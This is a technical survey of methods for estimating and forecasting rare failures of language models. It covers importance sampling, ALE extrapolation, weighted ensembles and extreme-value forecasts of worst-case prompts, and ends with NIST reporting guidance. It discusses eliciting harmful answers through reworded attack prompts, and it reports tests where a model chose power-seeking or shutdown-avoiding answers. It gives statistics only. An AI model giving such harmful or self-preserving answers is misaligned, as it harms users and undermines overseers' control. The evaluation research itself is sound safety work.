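Evaluators rarely know in advance which inputs are risky. Kim and colleagues had an algorithm learn this from the model's own failures. They used templates for grade-school mathematics problems, with slots for names and numbers that give about 100,000 versions of each problem. The algorithm, known as the cross-entropy method, dates from the 1990s:

1. Make every value in each slot equally likely.
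2. Draw a batch of problems, run the model on them and keep the failures.
3. For each slot, calculate what share of the failures had each value, using the weight *P*/*Q* for each failure.
4. Move the slot's probabilities a tenth of the way toward those shares. If there were no failures, leave them alone.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Mix the learned distribution with the original one, so that 10 to 50 percent of the final runs are still random, and apply the formula above.

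The last step ensures the test still includes inputs that looked safe during the learning rounds. It also limits the weights, which can't exceed 10 if at least a tenth of the runs are random.

The method works well when failures cluster, as in the earlier examples where a single value accounted for up to 86 percent of a model's failures. On a template about the ratio of sugar to water, Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to convert cups into teaspoons for no reason when the water side of the ratio was 1. On another, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had trouble multiplying 35 by 43.

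The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on that second template. No other combination of model and template gave a saving of more than about 17-fold, and many savings were below 5. The 156-fold saving also depended on taking a majority vote among 16 outputs for each answer. With a vote among four, the saving on the same template was only 1.06-fold. A larger vote removes random mistakes, so the failures that remain fall on fewer inputs. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may help less without a vote, which is how most people use a model. The published savings also assume the best batch size for each case, which an evaluator would have to guess.

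Even a modest efficiency gain can help detect differences that an ordinary benchmark misses, such as the 2.4-fold gap in failure rates between gpt-oss-20b and Qwen2.5-Math-7B reported earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failure rate was between theirs, at 0.033 percent, and all three models scored above 99.9 percent.

### Rare outputs from a single prompt

A prompt that looks safe can occasionally produce a harmful answer, because models sample outputs at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. They first took one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

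| Model | One most likely answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few answers per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but with 1,000 answers per request, it gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen did.

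As in other tests with many runs per prompt, grading errors could explain part of the increase. Even 1 false alarm in 10,000 answers would make 63 percent of harmless requests appear to fail. The low figure for Olmo 3 7B implies that random false alarms on its answers were rarer than about 1 in 50,000, but the grader may make more mistakes on other models' answers.

To measure these rates with fewer runs, the evaluator can apply importance sampling to outputs instead of inputs. The evaluator samples answers from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the copy would. Each probability is the product of the model's probabilities for each token in the answer, given the tokens before it. If the original would write a particular harmful answer once in 100,000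 runs and the copy would write it once in 100, the answer has a weight of 0.001.

The choice of copy matters because one that almost always gives harmful answers may word them in ways the original rarely would, which makes the weights very uneven. Angell and colleagues therefore compared several copies on a tenth of the requests, using a version of the cross-entropy method, and chose the one likely to give the steadiest estimates. They also mixed the copy's token probabilities with the original's to keep the two close.

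Estimates from 500 to 1,000 outputs per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 outputs, which is the basis for the reported 10- to 20-fold reduction in the number of outputs needed. But when the failure rate is very low, 10,000 outputs will often contain no failures, and the comparison left out requests with a count of zero. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of the lowest estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion.

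Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested a similar estimator at much lower rates in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). They chose more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million that depended on particular tokens in the output, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the compute used to train the copy.

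The estimates were still rough. With 128 outputs each from GPT-2 Small, 95 percent of repeated estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. For a true rate of 1 in 100 million, that range is about 1 in 6 million to 1 in 1.6 billion. The study used only two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates took so many samples.

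### From tested prompts to new ones

A rate estimated for one prompt may not apply when the same request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, generally keeping the meaning. Some rates changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording.

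The worst of 25 noisy estimates will tend to be too high, so the researchers checked with new samples. For each of 100 requests, they generated 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to its worst rewording. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the originals and 61 percent of the rewordings, so the differences were mostly real.

An evaluator who has estimated rates for many prompts can also forecast how risky the worst new prompt will be. Let *F*(*τ*) be the share of tested prompts with a per-item failure probability of at most *τ*. If new prompts come from the same source, the chance that at least one of *n* has a failure probability above *τ* is

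1 − *F*(*τ*)^*n*

If 2 percent of tested prompts produce harmful answers more than 10 percent of the time, a batch of 50 new prompts has a 64 percent chance of including at least one such prompt.

Angell and colleagues tested this on 7,725 reworded prompts, using 30 percent of them to forecast the worst case among the rest. The forecasts were close at several thresholds. But the test was fairly easy, because a random split of the rewordings puts versions of nearly every request in both parts. New requests could differ much more from the ones used to forecast.

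The formula also cannot forecast a failure probability higher than that of the riskiest prompt tested. If none of about 2,300 tested prompts has a failure probability above 50 percent, *F*(0.5) is 1, and the formula gives zero chance of finding a prompt above that level, even among a billion new ones. Forecasting at that scale requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, which extreme value theory can supply.

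### Extrapolating from versions that fail more often

Training a model to avoid a failure can make the failure too rare to count, so the developer can't measure how well the training worked. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) give an example from computer security in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write code that compares secret tokens without revealing anything about them through how long the comparison takes. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test. Two thousand runs usually show no failures either before or after training, and confirming that training had helped took a few hundred thousand runs.

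ALE estimates such rates from a numbered series of modified versions, in which the failure becomes steadily more common:

1. Amplify: create the series of versions.
2. Locate: generate a small number of ungraded outputs at each level. Use the change in token probabilities to choose a level where failures should be common but still increasing steadily.
3. Estimate: grade about 1,000 outputs at that level, then extrapolate back to the model of interest.

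The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line across levels. If *d* is the number of levels between the graded version and the model of interest, and *s* is the slope of the line, then

target rate ≈ measured rate × e^(−*sd*)

ALE also gets the slope from the graded outputs. The total failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so the slope of its logarithm is the average rate at which a failing output's log probability changes with the level. ALE can compute this rate directly from the token probabilities, so it needs only one level.

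Suppose 12 percent of outputs fail at a level five steps from the target level, and the natural log of the failure rate falls by 1.6 per step. The estimated failure rate at the target level is then 0.12 × e^(−8), or about 4 in 100,000. A 10 percent error in that slope changes the estimate by a factor of 2.2, and the effect grows as the evaluator extrapolates further.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. Twenty-nine of the rates were for single short expressions, and 12 were for complete functions from a security benchmark. Each ALE estimate used 1,024 graded outputs plus the ungraded ones, and 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count.

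The researchers also tried importance sampling on the same series, using a graded pilot to choose the level. On the short expressions, importance sampling was slightly more accurate than ALE, with a median error of 1.19-fold against 1.36-fold. ALE used about a quarter as many graded outputs, 14,300 against 56,100. But it generated 50,200 outputs in total, so it mainly reduces grading, which is a large advantage if people grade the outputs and a small one if a program does.

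An earlier method fits the line to failure rates measured at several levels. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report that it matched direct sampling on Qwen 3 4B with up to 30 times fewer runs. They took harmful requests on which the model had never complied in 100 runs and tested whether the method could pick out those on which it complied at least once in 100,000. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but its estimated rates could still be far off. Reichherzer and colleagues compared the two approaches with equal numbers of graded outputs and found a median error of 2.1-fold for a line fitted to four levels and 1.35-fold for ALE.

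Pernice and Aranguri found that their method worked much better than importance sampling, which seems to conflict with the results on short expressions. The results probably differ because Pernice and Aranguri took all their importance samples from a single heavily modified copy, whereas Reichherzer and colleagues first chose a suitable level, as Angell and colleagues had done with their copies.

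### Splitting and redirecting partial outputs

Some methods keep the original model and concentrate on partial outputs that seem likely to end in failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts one that physicists use to simulate slow events such as protein folding. The evaluator starts generating many answers, pauses them at intervals and sorts them into groups by how risky they look. The evaluator then copies some answers and drops others so that each group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its answers.

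Suppose two of 100 partial answers have turned hostile. Each answer has a weight of 0.01, so the two hostile ones have a total weight of 0.02. The evaluator makes 50 copies from those two, each with a weight of 0.0004, and keeps 50 of the other 98, each with a weight of 0.0196. If five of the hostile copies end in failure and no other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2 percent. The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it noisier. Since all 50 copies come from the same two partial answers, they provide less information than 50 independent answers.

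The gains so far are small. Liu and colleagues tested a tiny model trained on children's stories. It continued one opening with toxic text about 1.2 times in 100,000. Each estimate used 14,336 outputs. The best grouping used the model's internal activations early in the answer and a toxicity score later, and was as accurate as direct sampling with 2.2 times as many outputs. Grouping by toxicity score alone was only as accurate as direct sampling with 0.38 times as many outputs, and random grouping with 0.18 times as many.

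The researchers also applied Angell and colleagues' method to the same task. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, compared with an expected 2.9 in 100,000 for direct sampling with the same number of outputs. The method would therefore have been less precise than simple counting here, although it saved 10 to 20 times in its developers' tests. Savings measured on one model and one kind of failure may not carry over to another.

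Evaluators can reuse the weighted ensemble's outputs if they later widen the definition of failure. On another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the outputs. With the widest definition, the estimates from all four versions of their method were still within 15 percent of the direct count. Estimates from the two methods whose sampling had targeted the original definition were about 60 percent too low, because those methods had rarely produced the milder outputs that now counted as failures.

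Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, instead revise finished outputs. Their algorithm cuts an output at some point, has the model write a new ending, and is more likely to keep the result if it is closer to the rare event. They ran it with several strengths of this preference and combined the samples to estimate how often a small story model writes text that is very hard to read. Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000 and found none. They attribute this to the method's small changes at each step, which rarely lead to a very different kind of output.

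Another approach, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into more common steps. If one in ten of the samples that reach each of six successive thresholds passes it, the overall rate is 1 in a million. Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses splitting to estimate how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* had used importance sampling over inputs for the same task. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced them and gave an estimate of zero. Splitting on the model's internal activations reduced this problem, though the models had only one to four layers.

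Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depends on which errors matter most. Their method often did better than its main rival when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The rival, which tends to overestimate, could do better when underestimates counted more, as they might in a safety audit.

### Missed failures and unstable weights

The most serious errors come from failures that the test never produces. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post gave an example. Suppose a model calls users "buffoon" once in 100,000 runs and "numbskull" once in a million, and a modified copy says "numbskull" often but "buffoon" almost never. Extrapolating from the copy gives an insult rate of about 1 in a million, which is about one-eleventh of the true rate.

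Reichherzer and colleagues found the same problem in their tests on complete functions. In one task, the modified version's failures included none of the target model's failing programs. Both importance sampling estimates were too low by a factor of more than 60, and their 95 percent intervals were far from the true rate. ALE's extrapolation was only 1.3 times too high. In another task, where the modified version reproduced 12 percent of the target's failures, every estimate was too low, ALE's by a factor of eight.

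A few very large weights can also dominate an estimate. An output's weight is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens, so the problem grows with length. If the original model gives every token a probability 5 percent higher than the copy does, the weight is 2.7 after 20 tokens and about 17,000 after 200. In one experiment by Reichherzer and colleagues, a single output supplied 99.1 percent of an importance sampling estimate. When they took new samples from a slightly more modified version, that output did not appear, and the estimate was too low by a factor of 283. The median error over all 35 failure rates in the experiment was a factor of 1.33, though.

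Evaluators can check for large weights with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted failures that would be about as informative. If *w* is the weight of each observed failure, it is

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

In the example at the start of this section, 90 risky failures have an effective sample size of 90, even though the test overlooked a tenth of the risk. Adding one ordinary failure, with its weight of 1.98, reduces the effective sample size to 3.6. A low value is a clear warning, but a high one may only mean that the important failures are missing.

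Comparing two methods with different assumptions can reveal some missing failures. ALE reports an importance sampling estimate alongside its own, and the two differed 100-fold in the task where none of the failures matched. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both methods use the same modified version and can miss the same failures. Evaluators can also read any failures found by direct sampling and check whether the modified version produces the same kinds. They can first try a method on a failure common enough to count.

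None of these methods corrects for a grader's false alarms, which raise the estimate as much as they would in direct sampling. An acceptable response can have a much larger weight than a typical real failure, so one mistaken flag may outweigh dozens of correct ones. Evaluators should check the flagged responses with the largest weights first.

The access each method requires limits who can use it. Kim and colleagues' approach requires only choosing inputs and running the model. ALE and importance sampling over outputs require token probabilities from both the original model and a modified version, which outside evaluators of a closed model usually cannot get. The weighted ensemble requires pausing and continuing partial answers, and its best version also uses the model's internal activations.

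The published tests also differ greatly from the tasks that current agents perform. Angell and colleagues studied single replies from models that do not reason before answering. Most of Reichherzer and colleagues' failure rates came from outputs of at most 48 tokens. An agent may write thousands of tokens in one task, so the weights can grow much larger.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior without having to find an input that causes it. Such methods could estimate the probability of failures that no search or modified copy has produced.

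## Forecasting the worst cases at deployment volume

A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts may need to know what will happen over 10 million requests. Deployment simulation cannot measure failures that appear only at that volume, and the formula that Angell and colleagues used to forecast the worst new prompt cannot give a failure probability higher than that of the riskiest prompt in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. They measure how quickly the failure probability rises among these prompts and assume that it keeps rising in the same way at larger volumes.

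### Three quantities to forecast

Each prompt has its own failure probability *p*, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. They forecast three quantities for a deployment of *n* prompts.

| Quantity | Definition | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest *p* among the *n* prompts | Someone worried about an attacker who finds the best prompt and reuses it |
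| Behavior frequency | The share of prompts with *p* above a threshold, such as 50% | Someone who wants to know how many prompts fail routinely |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one run | Someone for whom a single failure is too many |

The aggregate risk is 1 minus the product of (1 − *p*) over all *n* prompts. If the prompts come at random from one source, each run fails with a probability equal to the mean of *p* over that source, so

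aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − mean *p*)^*n* ≈ 1 − exp(−*n* × mean *p*)

The mean failure rate is therefore the right target for anyone who wants to know whether a failure will happen at all. If every prompt fails once in 100,000 runs, no single prompt is likely to cause a failure, but 500,000 requests have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one.

A few extreme prompts can dominate the mean failure rate. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 fails half the time and all the others fail once in 10 million runs. The mean is 5.1 failures per million runs, and 98 percent of it comes from the rare prompts. Over a million requests, at least one failure is almost certain. But a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99 percent chance of including none of the rare ones. An evaluator who saw only the other prompts, and measured their failure rate perfectly, would put the chance of any failure in a million requests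 at about 10 percent.

### Extending a line through the ten riskiest prompts

The forecast takes six steps:

1. Draw *m* test prompts from the same source as the future requests, and estimate *p* for each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms.
3. Rank the scores. The share of all prompts that score at least as high as the *i*th highest is about *i*/(*m* + 1).
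4. Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores: log(share) = *aψ* + *b*.
5. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, set the share to 1/*n*, which gives *ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.
6. Convert the score back to a probability: *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

The score maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so extending the straight line never gives a probability above 1. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the highest of many independent results tends toward one of three shapes. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of results above a given level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have this kind of tail, by analogy with scaling laws for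 training, in which a model's loss falls as a power of the compute used.

Under this assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. If the top 1 percent of prompts starts at a failure probability of 0.0001 and the top 0.1 percent starts at 0.001, −log *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase gives the next three rows of the table.

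| Top share of prompts | −log *p* | Failure probability where it starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1 in a million | 2.91 | 5% |

The developer should expect the worst prompt in a million to fail about 5 percent of the time, but that figure depends heavily on the assumed curve. The failure probability rises tenfold between the two measured rows, and if it kept rising tenfold at each step, it would reach 100 percent for that prompt.

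The same curve implies that the riskiest 0.1 percent of prompts add about 3 in a million to the mean failure probability. Over a million requests, these prompts alone would create a 95 percent chance of at least one failure. If each of these prompts had a failure probability of exactly 0.001, the chance would be 63 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test covered 19 topics on dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful information. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence to measure worst-query risk and aggregate risk. This probability takes a single pass through the model to calculate. Whole sentences rarely have a high enough probability to cross a threshold, so the researchers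 measured behavior frequency using the probability of one key term, given the words before it in the sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 percent of cases. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a log-normal fit. The log-normal fit describes all the scores with one normal curve, so it predicts extreme prompts from typical ones. The table gives the average error for each quantity in orders of magnitude, where 1 is a factor of ten and 2 is a factor of 100.

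| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Since 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. But the average absolute error was below two percentage points, because the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny.

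Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the line's average error for the worst prompt by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but reduced the log-normal fit's error by only 0.08.

Checking for one exact sentence misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted any answer that contained a key term. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

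They also tried a setting without attackers. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to one application, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. On questions where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The advantage was small in these cases, where a developer most needs a forecast.

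Close decisions were also hard. The researchers used the forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack prompts. They chose correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. They were right 79 percent of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Ten points and one source of prompts

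The deployments in these tests were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test sets. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion requests would mean extending the line over six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to such volumes, but this is hard to check because establishing the true answer would take billions of runs.

A line fitted to ten points is uncertain even if the tail is straight. The best estimate of its slope from ten values has a standard error of about a third of the slope, and the standard error from ordinary least squares is somewhat larger. In the example above, changing how fast the score rises by one standard error, while holding the 1 percent point fixed, moves the one-in-a-million forecast from 5 percent to 1.4 or 14 percent.

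The method also assumes that deployment brings more prompts of the same kinds as the test. Suppose one kind makes up 1 in 10,000 requests and fails far more often than the rest. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of missing it, while a deployment of a million requests will include it about 100 times. If the test misses it, the line describes only the other kinds. The source of the prompts also matters. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, found that their estimates of how often models produce runaway outputs varied substantially with the artificial source they drew prompts from.

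An independent test on real prompts gave less encouraging results. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They forecast from 44 prompts at a time. For all eleven open models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were no more accurate for larger models than for smaller ones. This test is harder than any that Jones and colleagues ran, because the ten highest of 44 scores are the top 23 percent, a large share to treat as a tail.

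Schwarzer and Niekum also separate the causes of error. The ranking in step 3 tends to place the highest scores too near the middle of the distribution, which makes forecasts from ten points slightly too high on average even when the tail is straight. This may be why the original forecasts were too low only 34 percent of the time. A tail that bends can make forecasts too high or too low, and a kind of prompt missing from the test set makes them too low. The direction of the error is hard to predict. For a similar score on one small model, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were too low on average when they came from 1,000 test prompts, but too high when they came from 5,000 or 25,000.

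One remedy is to train the model until its tail is easy to forecast. On the toxic prompts, a cautious version of this training cut the squared forecast error to about a third and left ordinary replies almost unchanged. In earlier runs, the forecasts improved far more, but the trained models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. Anyone who trains a model this way has to check its behavior with measurements that the training did not use.

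### Extrapolating from a model's internal activations

Extrapolating from test scores cannot account for kinds of input that the test lacks. An earlier approach tries to avoid this problem by looking inside the model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a random input makes a small model output a particular next token, the same task that Parulekar and Liu later took up. Wu and Hilton ran over 4 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs.

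Their main extrapolation method records the model's activations just before it chooses a token and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across inputs. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,000 real records into over 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token, so the method does not need to find an actual input that produces it.

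Both this extrapolation method and importance sampling beat ordinary random sampling, but importance sampling was usually more accurate. The extrapolation assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. Parulekar and Liu attribute the method's tendency to overestimate the probability of rare events to this assumption, because language model activations contain extreme outliers. Wu and Hilton still consider such methods worth developing, because importance sampling fails whenever the search doesn't find a bad input. It is unclear how well extrapolation would work on a large model.

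### Power laws when the same items repeat

Volume also grows when people send the same prompts repeatedly. An evaluator may then want to know what share of prompts will have produced no failures after *k* runs each. A prompt that fails with probability *p* on each run has a (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of producing none, or about exp(−*kp*) when *p* is small, which falls exponentially with *k*. The average over many prompts with different values of *p* can fall much more slowly.

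Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show why. Suppose many items have failure probabilities near zero, with a density of about *Cp*^(*b* − 1) there, where *C* and *b* are positive constants. The share of items that never fail is then approximately

∫ *Cp*^(*b* − 1) exp(−*kp*) d*p* = *C* Γ(*b*) *k*^(−*b*)

where Γ is the gamma function, which depends only on *b*. The items that survive *k* runs are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*k*, and the share of such items shrinks as *k*^(−*b*). Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the density near zero must have this form.

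If failure probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, *b* is 1 and the share of items with no failures after *k* runs is 1/(*k* + 1). With a *b* of 0.3, ten times as many runs only halve the share, so if 40 percent of items have never failed after 100 runs, about 20 percent will still have no failures after 1,000 runs and 10 percent after 10,000. An evaluator who assumed that all items had the same failure probability would forecast 0.01 percent after 1,000 runs and wrongly conclude that those runs would reveal nearly every item's weakness.

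The data came from two earlier experiments, one with repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and one with repeated attacks using 159 harmful prompts. The chance of no success on each item fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average across items mostly followed a power law. The average fell faster than a power law for Llama 3 8B, because the attacks eventually succeeded on every prompt and no group of prompts had success rates near zero.

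To forecast the curve, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the number of successes on each item. With *N* runs per item, an evaluator can't measure a probability below 1/*N* but does know how many items had no successes, and the fitted distribution has to match that number. On artificial data, this method's relative error in estimating the exponent was about a tenth of that from fitting a line through the averages. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) instead proposes a beta-binomial fit with dynamic rather than uniform sampling.

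A power law predicts that every item will eventually fail, which may be false. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), which derives the same kind of decay from a beta distribution, adds a ceiling for items on which a model can never succeed. A hundred runs are too few to distinguish an item that fails once in a million runs from one that never fails, so the height of the ceiling is mostly a guess until the curve visibly flattens.

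### Checking claims about the shape of a tail

Both kinds of forecast depend on the shape of the distribution's tail, where there are the fewest results. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, sets out checks for claims about that shape. The checks apply to the tail index *ξ*, which is estimated by fitting a standard curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to all results above a high threshold. An index of 0 means the tail falls exponentially, as the line through the top ten assumes. A positive index means a heavier tail, and a negative index means the tail stops at a limit.

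Zhou asks whether two models with the same average and the same tail mean can still differ in tail index. Before looking at the main results, an evaluator fixes five conditions:

1. The two means are equal within a stated tolerance.
2. The means of the worst 10 percent are equal within a stated tolerance.
3. Enough results lie above the threshold.
4. The fitted curve passes a goodness-of-fit test for both models.
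5. The index stays about the same when the threshold moves slightly.

A difference counts only if it is also larger than 0.1 and the two confidence intervals do not overlap.

The third condition comes from a power calculation. The standard error of the index is about (1 + *ξ*)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of results above the threshold. To detect a difference of *Δ* between two models with 80 percent power, each needs at least

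*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + *ξ*)² / *Δ*²

| Difference in tail index | Results above the threshold, per model | Prompts per model if the tail is the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

These are minimums for an index near 0. In simulations with about 1,500 results above the threshold, the full rule detected a true difference of 0.15 about 90 percent of the time, but a difference of 0.10 less than half the time.

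Zhou applied the checks to four small open models, using 30,000 prompts from a toxicity benchmark and an automatic toxicity classifier. Three apparent findings failed:

- In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The pilot had only 100 results above the threshold, yet it passed the goodness-of-fit test.
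- All four models seemed to have very heavy tails, with indexes from 0.9 to 1.2. The classifier's scores cannot exceed 1, and toxic answers piled up just below that limit, which distorted the fit. After a transformation that removes the limit, log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), the indexes at the 99th percentile were between −0.18 and 0.
- At the 97th percentile, one pair of models met every condition except stability. At the 95th, 96th, 98th and 99th, no pair did.

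No pair of models passed. This is weak evidence that tail shape never matters, because only one of the six pairs was similar enough in mean and tail mean to compare, and its difference of 0.095 was just under the minimum. The checks have also never confirmed a real difference between language models, so it is unclear whether they would confirm one if it existed.

Jones and colleagues use a score that already removes the limits at 0 and 1, but their forecasts assume an index of 0 without comparing other tail shapes. Ten results are too few to test that assumption, because the formula above gives a standard error of about 0.3. In the worked example, curves with indexes of −0.3 and 0.3 can pass through the same two measured points, but their estimates for the top one in a million are 0.5 percent and 88 percent, respectively. The straight line's estimate of 5 percent is a reasonable central guess,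 but the measurements alone do not support it over either of the others.

### When to distrust an extrapolation

The easiest check is to forecast a result the evaluator already knows. With 1,000 test prompts, the evaluator can fit the line to a random 100, forecast the highest score among the other 900, and repeat this with many random splits. If the errors are often too large for the decision at hand over a ninefold increase, they will probably be worse over a thousandfold one. Accurate forecasts are less informative, because a kind of prompt missing from all 1,000 will not appear in any split.

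The evaluator can also refit the line to the top 20 and top 50 scores. If the tail is straight, the forecast should stabilize as the added points reduce the noise. If the forecast keeps moving in one direction, the tail is curved and a straight line doesn't fit it.

Reading the ten prompts used to fit the line also helps. If eight are rewordings of one request, they provide little more information than a single point. If the riskiest two differ in kind from the other eight, the slope mixes two groups, and the forecast should treat each separately.

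The failure probabilities may be unreliable too, unless they come directly from token probabilities. Suppose 10,000 prompts all have a true failure probability of 0.1 percent, and the evaluator runs each one 100 times. About 46 prompts will fail at least twice by chance, so the ten highest observed rates will be 2 or 3 percent, at least twenty times the true rate. The evaluator should rerun the highest-ranked prompts and estimate their failure rates from the new runs alone.

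## Writing the report and setting a release rule

After measuring or forecasting a tail, an evaluator has to report it in enough detail for others to check the result. Someone then has to decide whether the system is good enough to release. Official guidance is more useful for writing the report than for making that decision.

### What official guidance recommends

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or test AI systems, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It treats measuring worst-case behavior as an emerging practice and says that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case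 behavior." It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item.

Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to go further and have evaluators report worst-case outcomes, how severe the failures were, and how much results on each task varied between runs. They also want evaluators to publish transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. In their own tests on τ-bench, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model, which a final score would not reveal.

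In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil rights and civil society groups asked NIST to define discriminatory outputs as a kind of worst-case behavior. Evaluators would have to test for these outputs wherever civil rights law applies and report results separately for each protected group.

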